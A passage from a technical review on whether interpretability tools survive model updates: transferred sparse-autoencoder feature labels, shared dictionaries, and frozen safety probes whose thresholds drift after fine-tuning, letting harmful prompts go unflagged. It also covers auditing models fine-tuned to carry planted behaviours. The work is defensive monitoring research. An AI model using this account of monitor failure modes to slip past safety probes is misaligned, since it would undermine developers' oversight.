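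A second test gave a much higher score. Puri and colleagues took 454 neurons from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, generated texts from each neuron's description, and used the Gemma features active on those texts as a query to find the neuron. The right neuron nearly always ranked first (a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97, where 1 is perfect). Linear regression scored 0.85 when fitted on 10,000 texts but only 0.03 on 500,000, so the rotation condition matters a great deal. However, the test used only neurons with reliable descriptions. It apparently ranked only those 454, since the paper's chance score of 0.015 matches what ranking 454 candidates at random would give. This is easier than finding the right neuron among all those in the layer.

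Steering also worked in the new models. The researchers tested ten concepts built from labelled Gemma features. Faithfulness was 24–55% when they steered one layer and 85% when they steered five layers of Llama at once, compared with at most 7% for random directions. A query can combine several features (the paper's "sleeping" example uses 14), so these results support reusing groups of related labels more than reusing any single label.

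### Predicting a new model from older ones

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train one dictionary of 65,536 features on a panel of four instruction-tuned models with 7–9 billion parameters. As in a crosscoder, one encoder reads all the models and each model has its own decoder. Researchers label the features once. For a new model, they fit only a linear decoder:

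$$z(x) = E(h_1(x), h_2(x), h_3(x), h_4(x)), \qquad \hat{h}_{\text{new}}(x) = D_{\text{new}}\, z(x)$$

The feature strengths $z(x)$ come entirely from the four panel models' activations on text $x$. The new model's activation is used only to fit $D_{\text{new}}$.

This limits what a developer can learn about the new model from a label. Suppose a new chatbot had learned nothing about medicine. The feature "medication dosages" would still be active on "400 mg twice daily", because the panel models represent dosages. The evidence about the new chatbot is in its decoder. A long direction for this feature would mean that the chatbot's activations tend to shift when the feature is active in the panel. A developer who wanted to monitor dosages this way would also have to run all four panel models on every text.

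Even the decoder lengths are hard to interpret. Wu and Che report a length-based score for each model on four features, with subjects from phishing to robots, from a dictionary trained partly on Qwen2.5 7B's activations. Qwen scored 0.12–0.15 on all four, while the other models scored 0.46–0.96. Qwen's low scores probably reflect something general about its activations, since it is unlikely to lack all four concepts.

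Wu and Che trained two dictionaries, one without Mistral 7B and one without Qwen, to measure how well a new model can be attached. The loss columns show how much next-token prediction worsened when the reconstruction replaced the model's activations.

| Model | FVU, in panel | FVU, left out | Loss increase, in panel | Loss increase, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
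| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 1.04 |

The labelled features missed more than half of the variation in both held-out models. Wu and Che interpret the gap as a measure of how much of a model lies outside the panel. But adding Qwen to the panel lets the dictionary learn Qwen's features and also lets the encoder read Qwen's activations. The second change could reduce the error even if Qwen had no unusual concepts.

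Wu and Che subtract the labelled features' reconstruction from the new model's activation and train a second, smaller SAE on the remainder, which they call the residual channel. The second SAE's features have no labels, so they need the full labelling process.

They tested this by fine-tuning Mistral and Qwen to promote an invented dessert brand, defend Ptolemy's astronomy or advocate for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six runs they report, a feature for the planted behaviour ranked first among the residual SAE features that were more active in transcripts with the behaviour than in control transcripts. In the Mistral models, the best feature for the planted behaviour ranked 12th on average in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder. But the comparison is uneven, because the ordinary SAE and the crosscoder were trained on 400 million tokens, while the residual SAE was trained on 360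 transcripts collected to show the planted behaviour or its absence. An ordinary SAE trained on the same transcripts might also have ranked the right feature first.

The residual channel lists what is unusual relative to the panel, so it can't show a behaviour that all the panel models share. To find what an update added, a developer would need to include the previous version in the panel.

Some of the labelled features affected the held-out models' output. Wu and Che picked up to ten features whose strength differed most between refusals and compliant answers, then added the new model's directions for them. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 28% to 58% in Mistral and from 74% to 98% in Qwen, and neither model refused any of 100 harmless prompts. This is evidence of survival in the third sense for a group of features, but it doesn't test their labels, because Wu and Che chose the features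 by their activity.

### One adapter pair per model

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, connect models through a shared space of 3,072 dimensions, the Universal Activation Bus. Each model $m$ has an encoder into this space and a decoder out of it:

$$E_m(h) = \Phi_{\text{in}}(A_m N_m(h)), \qquad D_m(z) = N_m^{-1}(B_m \Phi_{\text{out}}(z))$$

$N_m$ rescales the model's activations to a standard form. $A_m$ and $B_m$ are linear maps specific to that model, and $\Phi_{\text{in}}$ and $\Phi_{\text{out}}$ are small networks that all the models share. Training rewards rebuilding each model's activation from its own shared vector, rebuilding it from the other models' vectors, and giving the same text similar vectors in every model.

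The researchers trained the bus on four models with 2–4 billion parameters, then froze it. To connect a fifth model, OLMo 2 7B, they trained only its two linear maps, both to reconstruct OLMo's activations and to place each text's vector close to the average of the four original models' vectors for that text. They used 100,000 text positions by default, but 10,000 gave nearly all of the final accuracy at recognising the same text across models.

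Kim and colleagues then trained a single SAE with 32,768 features on the shared vectors of the four original models. OLMo's activations pass through its own encoder and then through this SAE, so the feature strengths come from OLMo itself. On the same text, the sets of 32 active features in OLMo and in each original model had an average overlap (features active in both, divided by features active in either) of 0.60–0.61, or about 24 features in common. OLMo was not used to train the SAE, but it overlapped with the original models as much as they overlapped with each other.

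These results apply only to models that passed a screening test. Before training the bus, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map from each candidate to Llama 3.2 3B and checked whether the map could pick out the same text from 4,096 options. Qwen3, SmolLM2, Falcon3 and OLMo 2 succeeded at least 98% of the time. Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B, Yi-1.5 6B and Apertus 8B succeeded less than 5% of the time, so the researchers excluded them. The test needs no labels, so a developer could use it to check early whether a replacement model is suitable. Failing it doesn't mean a model has different concepts, since other methods have connected Gemma and Mistral models.

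Inserting the SAE's reconstruction raised OLMo's prediction loss by 0.40, compared with 0.13 for an SAE trained on OLMo alone. Kim and colleagues describe this as keeping 94% of the ordinary SAE's usefulness, but their baseline is setting the activation to zero, which raises the loss by 4.5. Almost any reasonable reconstruction would score well against that baseline.

Some information is lost before the SAE is applied. OLMo's activations have 4,096 dimensions, while the bus has 3,072. Mapping OLMo's rescaled activations into the bus and back preserved 73% of their variance. For Qwen3 14B, the largest model connected to the bus, the figure was 59%. If a developer expects later models to be larger, the shared space should be wider than the first models need.

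Kim and colleagues give two features as examples, one active on number words and one on nationalities. They chose both from the features with the highest agreement between models, and they didn't score any labels. They also tested probes for nine properties, such as toxicity and sentiment. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.966 on the original models and, without any changes, 0.959 on OLMo. In another test, they translated activations for a natural language autoencoder trained on Qwen2.5 7B. Given the autoencoder's descriptions, a classifier identified which of nine kinds of text had produced them with 95% accuracy for Qwen2.5 and 85% for OLMo. But it recognised only 6% of OLMo's sentiment texts, even though the sentiment probe worked well, so a high average score can hide the failure of one concept.

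### Training a dictionary to be shared

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) give the fullest test so far of a reusable dictionary in *SharedSAE*. They trained the dictionary on four base models from different families: Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The dictionary has 32,768 features, of which 128 are active at a time.

Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so a feature has a different direction in every model, but it keeps the same number. Training pushes feature 4,127, for example, to be active on the same text in all four models. The method is therefore designed for survival in the second sense, and the first sense doesn't apply.

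The models' tokenizers split text differently, so one may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". For each model, the researchers extended a window of tokens until all the windows contained the same text, then took the activation at the last token. In 93% of cases, each window was a single token.

Each encoder computes a strength for every feature, giving a list $a_m$ for model $m$. A joint selection then picks the features that all four models will use:

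$$I = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\sum_{m=1}^{4} \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}\right)$$

Each model keeps its own strengths for the features in $I$ and sets the rest to zero. Dividing each list of strengths by its Euclidean length stops one model from dominating. Suppose there are two models and three features, of which two can be active. Llama's strengths are (3, 4, 0) and Gemma's are (800, 0, 600). Adding them without dividing gives (803, 4, 600), which selects the first and third features and leaves out Llama's strongest feature. Dividing first gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6), which add up to (1.4, 0.8, 0.6) and select the first and second. Typical activation lengths in these models differ by a factor of about a thousand, and in a version without the division, Gemma contributed 93% of the total.

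A developer who uses the dictionary later will want to run only one model, so in half of the training steps Ognev and colleagues let the strengths of one randomly chosen model determine the selection for all four. They call this model dropout. An early version of the dictionary trained without it explained only 16% of the variance in Gemma's activations when Gemma ran alone, compared with 73% with model dropout.

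The training loss has two main parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m} \frac{\lVert x_m - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2}{\lVert x_m \rVert^2} + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{m \neq m'} \frac{\lVert x_{m'} - \hat{x}_{m \to m'} \rVert^2}{\lVert x_{m'} \rVert^2}$$

The first term of the training loss is each model's error in rebuilding its own activation $x_m$. The second is the error in rebuilding the activation of model $m'$ from the rescaled feature strengths of model $m$, using the decoder of $m'$. This second term ties each feature number to the same content in every model. A smaller third term brings unused features back into use.

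The table compares the variance explained by the shared dictionary, with each model running alone, to that of an ordinary SAE trained for each model:

| | Qwen3 | Llama 3.2 | OLMo 2 | Gemma 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 83.8% | 80.7% | 81.2% | 86.8% | 83.1% |
| Shared dictionary | 80.4% | 79.4% | 79.5% | 82.1% | 80.3% |

On average, the shared dictionary explains 96.6% as much variance as ordinary SAEs. Inserting its reconstructions into the models changes their predictions a little more, with an average KL divergence from the original predictions of 0.33, compared with 0.27 for ordinary SAEs.

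A shared feature's strengths in two models had a median correlation of 0.79. Matching features between separately trained SAEs gave a median of 0.43 for different models and 0.77 for two SAEs trained on the same Qwen model. The shared features were therefore about as consistent across four model families as matched features were within one model, although the within-model figure comes from a single pair of SAEs. Agreement was lower on individual tokens, where all four models had an average of 59 of their 128 active features in common. These 59 alone explained 72.5% of the variance.

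### Attaching later models

To attach a new model, Ognev and colleagues freeze everything that belongs to the original four and train only the new model's encoder, decoder and constants. The original models jointly select which 128 features to use for each piece of text in half of the training steps, and the new model's own feature strengths determine the selection in the rest. Training took about an hour on one GPU, and the new model can then run without the original four.

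| New model | Relation to the original models | Variance explained, relative to its own SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Each original model, left out in turn | A different family | 97.9% (average) |
| Qwen3.5 2B | A newer Qwen with a different architecture | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Post-trained version of an original model | 100.6% |
| Hunyuan 1.8B | Another company's model | 101.0% |

Qwen3.5 2B is the most relevant model to a developer replacing a product, because it belongs to the generation after Qwen3 and uses a different attention mechanism in three-quarters of its blocks. Ognev and colleagues say that Hunyuan came out after they had trained the dictionary, but they cite a 2025 release and list training software from 2026, so Hunyuan is better evidence about an unrelated model than about a later one.

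The percentages look slightly too high because, for the four held-out models, they are relative to SAEs that had made only eight passes through the data and were still improving. Measured against the fully trained SAEs in the previous table, the average would be about 95%. The shorter training may also explain why two of the models scored above 100%.

Ognev and colleagues also tried simpler ways of attaching models to their own dictionary. These are the shares of an ordinary SAE's explained variance:

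| What they fit for the new model | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear maps to and from one original model | 69.2% | 67.0% |
| Decoder only | 79.5% | 88.1% |
| Encoder and decoder | 98.4% | 97.2% |

The first row resembles Puri and colleagues' approach, and the second resembles Wu and Che's. Giving the new model its own encoder removed most of the error that remained with a decoder alone. This suggests that much of the variation Wu and Che place outside their panel is not due to unfamiliar concepts, since a dictionary trained on other models can represent it if the encoder reads the new model's activations.

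### Do the labels fit every model?

Reconstruction and correlation are only indirect evidence about labels. Ognev and colleagues therefore wrote one label for each of 100 features, based on the texts that most activated the feature across the four original models. They then scored each label in each model on the FADE measures (clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness). Only 10.6% of the label-model pairs had a clarity of at least 0.9, and the paper's main averages cover only these pairs.

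Sharing the dictionary doesn't seem to be why so few labels passed, since only 4.1–10.2% passed for ordinary SAEs labelled the same way. But the filter guarantees a high average clarity, and the averages cover only about 42 combinations, so they are weak evidence about a typical label.

To test transfer, the researchers took the labels that passed in at least one model, 17.2% of the total, and averaged their scores over all four:

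| | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations that passed | 0.979 | 0.642 | 0.463 | 0.281 |
| The same labels in all four models | 0.850 | 0.569 | 0.401 | 0.207 |

A clarity of 0.850 means that about 92% of the time, a text written from the label activates the feature more strongly than a random text does. This average includes the models in which the label had already passed. If about 17 labels passed in at least one model, they make 68 label-model combinations, of which about 42 passed. The remaining 26 must have had an average clarity of about 0.64, which corresponds to a success rate of 82%. A label that was very clear in one model was therefore usually very clear in one or two others and noticeably worse in the rest.

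Without the filter, the scores for clarity, responsiveness and purity were also correlated between models, at about 0.92 for each measure. So how well a label fits one model tends to predict how well it fits the others. However, a vague label, such as "prepositions and articles" for one feature, could raise the correlation by scoring poorly in every model.

In another test, the researchers used a labelling model to write four labels for each of 90 features, one from each tested model's own texts. All four labels described the same concept for 88 of the features. However, the researchers had picked features whose strengths correlated well across models, so the labelling model was probably given many of the same texts each time. Labels for other features sometimes diverged. One feature's label mentioned marijuana or drugs in three models, but in OLMo it was "food or drug-related terms".

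Ognev and colleagues report label scores only for the models used to train the dictionary, not for those attached later, so the most important test for reuse is missing. For three of the attached models, they checked six features, including ones for positive judgements, the conditional "would" and programming operations. The features' strengths in the attached models correlated with those in the original models at 0.64–0.99, with the programming feature lowest. These six had already passed a strict search for features that track one concept in all four original models, so they probably transfer better than most. A developer could test the old labels by scoring them on the attached model's own feature strengths, with no further training.

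### Shared meaning and shared effect

The evidence that labels can be reused is weaker for what a feature does to the output. Faithfulness was low for the transferred labels (0.207), and its correlation between models was 0.37, far below the 0.92 for the measures of meaning. Labels for ordinary SAEs had higher faithfulness (0.32–0.41). The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with so few labels the test could easily have missed a real loss.

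The researchers also gave each feature an input score, for how well it tracks patterns in the text the model reads, and an output score, for how clearly it affects what the model writes. Between models, the input scores had an average correlation of 0.52 and the output scores 0.48. A feature's effect on one model's output therefore only moderately predicts its effect on another's.

Ognev and colleagues strengthened the same feature in two models and listed the 30 tokens that each model became most likely to produce. The median overlap was 0.19, compared with 0 for mismatched features. This understates the agreement, because two models can promote different words for the same concept. A feature for rock layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and Chinese words with the same meaning in Qwen. Other disagreements were real, such as those between features for word fragments, which promoted unrelated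 tokens in every model.

Steering worked best for broad topics. Across the 12 features tested, steering at a moderate strength raised the share of continuations containing the labelled concept by 16–22 percentage points, with little loss of coherence. Random features changed that share by at most 4 points. Features for rock layers and for text in capitals worked in all four models at a higher strength, while those for month names and citation years never worked in any. The last two activate on a kind of token without making the model produce it, so their labels may describe the input accurately but be useless for predicting the output.

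Kim and colleagues also used the bus to translate Llama's activation from halfway through the model and inserted the result into Qwen. Qwen's later layers then completed a sentence about which AI model it was, and the completion named Qwen. Across all pairs of models, the combined system's next token matched the receiving model's own 72–88% of the time, far more often than it matched the other model's. The test exaggerates the receiving model's influence, because the researchers replaced only the activation at the last position and the receiving model had processed the rest of the text itself. Still, it shows that equivalent activations can have different effects because each model's later layers use them differently.

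For the invented medical chatbot, a developer could provisionally copy the label "medication dosages" to an attached model and check it on new texts. Even if the label passed that check, the developer would need a new steering test before claiming that the feature makes the chatbot more likely to write "mg".

### How far the evidence goes

The SharedSAE results come from models with 1–2 billion parameters and from English educational web pages. Nearly all are for a single layer, about 85% of the way through each model. A smaller run at half depth gave similar reconstruction, and the median correlation fell only slightly, to 0.72, on Wikipedia text. The only post-trained model was an easy case because its base version was among the original four. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on models as large as those in commercial products, or in other languages.

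Training also rewards some of the agreement that Ognev and colleagues measure. They acknowledge this for two of their three criteria, that the models use the same features and that the features' strengths correlate across models. They argue that training never directly rewards shared meaning, that agreement remains when each model runs alone, and that it extends to models attached after the dictionary was frozen. In their test on artificial data with 512 known concepts, forcing the models to share features recovered the concepts just as well as matching features across separate SAEs.

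The argument from attached models is only partly convincing, because attachment trains the new encoder on features that the original models selected. Attachment does show that a simple encoder can find much of the same information in a new model's activations on text it wasn't trained on. Some of that information may just be which word the model is processing. Attaching a network with random weights would show how much agreement this alone produces, but the paper doesn't report that control.

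A developer who relies on a shared dictionary also has to archive it, because if the original weights are lost, a new training run may produce a dictionary that the old labels don't fit. Three runs with different seeds explained nearly the same share of variance, but this doesn't mean they learned the same features.

Like any frozen SAE, the shared dictionary can't gain a feature for a concept that first appears in a new model. If the concept is rare, as a newly learned unsafe behaviour might be, its absence could go unnoticed because it lowers the explained variance only slightly. Wu and Che's residual channel offers a possible remedy. After attaching a model, a developer could train a small second SAE on what the shared dictionary fails to reconstruct, and write new labels only for that SAE's features. Neither paper tests this combination.

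## Do probes trained on the old model still work on the new one?

Researchers have tested probes against model updates more directly than they have tested SAE features. A probe is not a feature. Researchers train a probe on examples they have already sorted, such as harmful and harmless requests, whereas an SAE learns its features without them. But both read activations in a similar way. A linear probe computes a score from the activation $x$,

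$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

and raises an alarm if $s$ reaches a threshold $T$. An SAE's encoder computes each feature's strength in the same form before it applies ReLU or TopK. Tests of frozen probes therefore show what can happen when a developer keeps using a fixed direction after the model beneath it changes. They mostly concern the second sense of survival, whether the direction still responds to the same inputs.

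### Quantization and fine-tuning

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B and kept them frozen through twelve kinds of update. The probes detected four properties at six layers, and Duan trained each probe five times on different samples. This gave 2,520 combinations. Duan measured each probe's AUROC and called a fall of at least 0.05 a large drop.

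Quantization caused large drops in 1.9% of cells, and no probe fell below an AUROC of 0.70, Duan's limit for a usable probe. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, caused large drops in 43.3% of cells and left 13.75% below the limit. Merging the added weights into the model gave almost identical results. QLoRA, which trains the added weights on a quantized model, caused large drops in 53.75% of cells. However, the QLoRA figure comes only from safety training, while the LoRA figure also includes general instruction training and training to remove personal information.

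Some properties were much more fragile than others. These results cover all the updates:

| Property | Median AUROC before | Median change | Large drops | Below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

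Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow property, which a model may represent in directions that fine-tuning can easily disturb. Some of the fine-tuning also directly trained the models to handle this information differently. But safety training hardly affected the refusal probes, so retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the probe for it. The privacy probes started closest to 0.70, which partly explains why so many fell below it.

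The 1,440 LoRA and merged-LoRA cells come from only six fine-tuning runs, three per model, so the exact percentages could change a lot with other training data. The gap between quantization and fine-tuning is still large enough to be convincing for these two models.

### Why a retrained probe recovers

A frozen probe can fail even if the model still represents the property. Suppose harmful prompts produce activations near (1, 0) in the old model and harmless ones near (−1, 0). A probe with $w = (1, 0)$ separates them. If fine-tuning rotates the activations by a quarter turn, to near (0, 1) and (0, −1), the old probe gives every prompt about the same score. The two groups are as far apart as before, so a new probe with $w = (0, 1)$ would separate them.

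In a check of 42 cells, Duan found that probes retrained on the updated models regained a median of 98.1% of the AUROC that the frozen probes had lost. This is evidence that fine-tuning had mostly moved the information to another direction rather than erasing it.

Realigning the new model's activations with the old model's takes only unlabelled prompts, whereas retraining a probe takes labelled examples. The developer runs the same prompts through both models and fits a map $A$ from the new activations to the old ones, much as Chen and colleagues did between models of different sizes. The old probe then scores $A\,x^{\text{new}}$ instead of $x^{\text{new}}$. In the example above, $A$ would undo the quarter turn. To do this, the developer has to keep either the old model or its activations on the stored prompts.

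Duan tried realignment on 216 cells, and it repaired all 111 that needed repair. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but the typical result was much better. Realigned privacy probes had an AUROC of 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. When Duan shuffled the pairs of activations before fitting the map, the probes got worse, so the repair depended on a real correspondence between the models.

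### Large rotations can be harmless

A direction can also rotate a long way without hurting a probe's performance. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a distilled reasoning model (the base model trained on a stronger model's outputs). The probes detected unsafe requests in XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which the safe requests also use alarming words, such as one about killing a Python process.

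Tsatsos found that the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17–35 degrees between the base models and their successors, yet the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A probe's score depends only on the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction $w$, so movement at right angles to $w$ doesn't affect it. If the rotation alone had weakened the probes, they would have kept about $\cos\theta$ of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, or 82–86% in the distilled models, but they kept 88–98%.

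These results conflict with Duan's less than they seem to. Duan's refusal probes used XSTest too and rarely failed. Tsatsos also chose the best layers for each base model, while Duan tested six fixed layers, including early ones. Whether privacy probes would survive distillation equally well is unknown.

The angle between old and new directions is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works. A probe can survive in the second sense without surviving in the first. The angle is also hard to measure, because researchers estimate each direction from a sample of prompts. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, found a cosine of 0.965 between the refusal directions of a small Qwen model before and after 4-bit quantization. Within the quantized model alone, directions estimated from two halves of the same prompts had an average cosine of 0.980. Some of the apparent rotation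 is therefore sampling error, though Varshney concludes that the direction did move.

### How ranking can hold while alarms fail

AUROC measures whether positive examples score higher than negative ones, and it takes no account of the threshold. In the following invented example, the scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful requests have mean 2 and the same spread. The developer sets the threshold at 2.33 so that about 1% of harmless requests trigger an alarm. An update then adds 1.3 to every score:

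| | Threshold | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2.33 | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |
| After, old threshold | 2.33 | 15% | 83% | 0.92 |
| After, new threshold | 3.63 | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |

Every score rose by the same amount, so the order of the requests and the AUROC are unchanged. But the old threshold, which was 2.33 standard deviations above the average score for harmless requests, is now only 1.03 above it. If the chatbot receives 100,000 harmless requests a day, false alarms rise from about 1,000 to 15,000.

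Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found a very similar case in a real model. They trained probes for harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and kept both frozen through 16 public model updates. When Mistral 7B changed from a base model to an assistant, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. The table shows this update with four others:

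| Update | False alarms, new rate relative to old | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to assistant | 17.4 times | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to assistant | 6.8 times | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 times | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo 2 7B, preference training | 1.05 times | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
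| Mistral 7B assistant, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 times | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The ratios are averages over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, which is why the first is 17.4 and not 15. The last row is the most worrying for safety because the probe missed many more harmful prompts. False alarms almost stopped, and AUROC again hardly changed.

Shire and Kim made 18 comparisons in total, because they tested two updates on a second set of prompts. False alarms at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one. Duan's criteria, which use only AUROC, would have flagged none of them. Eight of the ten increases came from the first group of updates, most of which turned a base model into an assistant. But Shire and Kim gave the models in that group prompts without the usual chat formatting, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

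A shift in the average is only part of the explanation. If an update multiplied every score in the invented example by 1.5, the order would stay the same, but about 6% of harmless requests would reach the old threshold. Shire and Kim therefore modelled both changes, by converting each old score $s$ on a harmless prompt to

$$\tilde{s} = \mu_1 + (s - \mu_0)\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the old average and standard deviation, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the new ones. Across 120 comparisons at different layers where the false-alarm rate had clearly moved, this predicted the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 103. A shift in the average alone did so in 32. The formula uses scores from the updated model, so it explains the change after the fact and can't forecast it.

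The content of the fine-tuning data also matters. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B for 25 steps, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target after training on general instructions and 21 times its target after training on safety data. They ran each kind of training only once, but the result suggests that a short safety update can disrupt a safety alarm.

### Resetting the threshold

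A developer can detect this problem by storing the harmless prompts used to set the original threshold, running them through the updated model and counting the alarms. In Shire and Kim's first group, this check caught 94% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a check based on AUROC. The stored-prompt check gave a false warning in 11% of the other cases.

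The developer can use the same prompts to reset the threshold. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the developer sorts the new scores and sets the threshold at the tenth highest. This brought the average false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons in the first group. An individual reset is less exact because it depends on about ten prompts. By chance alone, the true rate after a reset on 1,000 prompts will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. With 5,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 0.7–1.3%. The prompts also need to resemble what users currently send.

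Resetting the threshold doesn't fully restore the detection rate. In the Mistral example, the probe flagged 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset. The loss can be much greater if the update weakened the signal instead of shifting it. In Varshney's test on artificial scores, a shift reduced accuracy from 0.735 to 0.550 without changing AUROC, and resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift. When Varshney weakened the signal relative to the noise, a reset recovered only 17–37% of the loss. Plotting the new scores against the old ones for the same prompts helps distinguish a shift from a weaker signal. A pure shift moves every point by the same amount, while a weaker signal flattens the line or scatters the points.

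Realignment did not reliably replace a reset. Shire and Kim tested two kinds of map on the two groups of public updates and on nine fine-tuning runs of their own. One map was fitted by regression, and the other was limited to rotations and reflections, like the Procrustes maps that connect models to a labelled dictionary. The false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with the regression map and in 13 with the rotation map.

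One possible reason is that regression tends to pull predictions towards the average. If realigned scores had only 80% of their original spread in the invented example, a threshold of 2.33 would flag about 0.2% of harmless requests instead of 1%. Shire and Kim's tests of this explanation gave mixed results. Whatever the cause, a map can be accurate for typical prompts and still misplace the few highest scores, which determine the false-alarm rate. Duan's results are compatible with this because they measure ranking. If an update has damaged a probe's ranking, the developer can realign the probe and then reset its threshold on the realigned scores.

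A simpler correction can make the problem worse. Probes usually rescale each number in the activation using its average and spread in the training data, and a developer might recalculate the average and spread from recent traffic. Half of Shire and Kim's training data was harmful, compared with 1% of their simulated traffic. Recalculating from this traffic moved ordinary prompts towards the middle of the old scale, where the boundary between harmless and harmful lies, and false alarms rose to between 5 and 24 times the target.

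### Describing activations by their angles to fixed examples

Another approach is to train the probe on measurements that change less between models. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a few hundred fixed examples, called anchors. For anchor $a_j$, the angle is

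$$r_j(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x) \cdot g(a_j)}{\lVert g(x) \rVert\,\lVert g(a_j) \rVert}\right)$$

where $g(x)$ joins the activations from all layers into one long vector. With 300 anchors, every model produces 300 numbers per prompt, even if the models have different sizes. Rotating all of a model's activations together leaves these angles unchanged. A developer can therefore apply an old probe to a new model after running the anchors through it, without fitting anything. The probes on the shared activation bus, by contrast, need an adapter for each model.

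Bakker and Louizos trained probes on one model and applied them to others. The transferred probes detected unsafe responses in two datasets with AUROCs of 0.864 and 0.836, compared with 0.949 and 0.875 for probes trained on the model being tested. Transfer sometimes failed completely. A transferred probe for predicting whether a maths solution would be correct scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS 20B, close to guessing, although a probe trained on that model scored 0.79. A failed transfer therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the information, just as a feature's absence from a retrained SAE doesn't.

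They also repeated part of Duan's test, training probes on XSTest and then quantizing two Qwen2.5 models or fine-tuning them to refuse harmful requests. The table gives the change in AUROC for ordinary probes and for anchored probes that combine six layers:

| Update | Model | Ordinary probe | Anchored probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantization | Qwen2.5 3B | −0.036 | −0.003 |
| 4-bit quantization | Qwen2.5 7B | −0.002 | +0.001 |
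| LoRA, 256 examples | Qwen2.5 3B | −0.097 | −0.033 |
| LoRA, 256 examples | Qwen2.5 7B | −0.081 | −0.003 |
| QLoRA, 512 examples | Qwen2.5 3B | −0.098 | −0.033 |
| QLoRA, 512 examples | Qwen2.5 7B | −0.058 | −0.012 |

The anchored probes clearly held up better, but much of the benefit may come from combining six layers rather than from using angles. In this test, Bakker and Louizos compared new activations with the anchors' old activations, so the angles would change if the update rotated the model's activations. Recomputing the anchors on the updated model didn't reliably help. On the 7B model, anchored probes that used one layer at a time did worse than ordinary probes, losing 0.130 after the LoRA update. An ordinary probe that uses all six layers would be a fairer comparison.

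The ordinary probes also degraded much more here than Duan's refusal probes typically did, even though both used XSTest. A developer can't assume that a probe will survive fine-tuning just because a similar one survived someone else's. Since these results are also AUROC scores, the developer would still need to check an anchored probe's threshold.

### Thresholds for labelled features

Suppose the medical chatbot's developer sets an alarm to go off when the feature "medication dosages" reaches a strength of 5. After fine-tuning, texts about doses may still activate the feature more strongly than other texts, so the label still fits. But if the feature's strength has risen on all texts, recipes that call for 200 g of flour may now set off the alarm too.

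Some label tests would miss this. The clarity score of Puri and colleagues, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the feature's strengths, so it doesn't change if that order stays the same. The developer therefore needs to run stored messages that don't mention doses through the new model and count the false alarms. Running messages that do mention doses would show how many the alarm misses.

Unlike a probe's threshold, a feature's threshold in a TopK SAE can also fail when an update strengthens other features, because the SAE keeps only the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. If dosage messages now have a strength of zero, lowering the alarm threshold won't help. The encoder's value before the cutoff may still separate the two kinds of message, in which case the developer can set a new threshold on that value.

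These studies tested probes, so they can't show how often thresholds on SAE features fail. Duan's privacy results suggest that narrow features such as "medication dosages" deserve particular attention. A direct test would need to measure the false-alarm rates of many labelled features before and after the same update.

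## What do regulators ask for when a model changes, and can feature records supply it?

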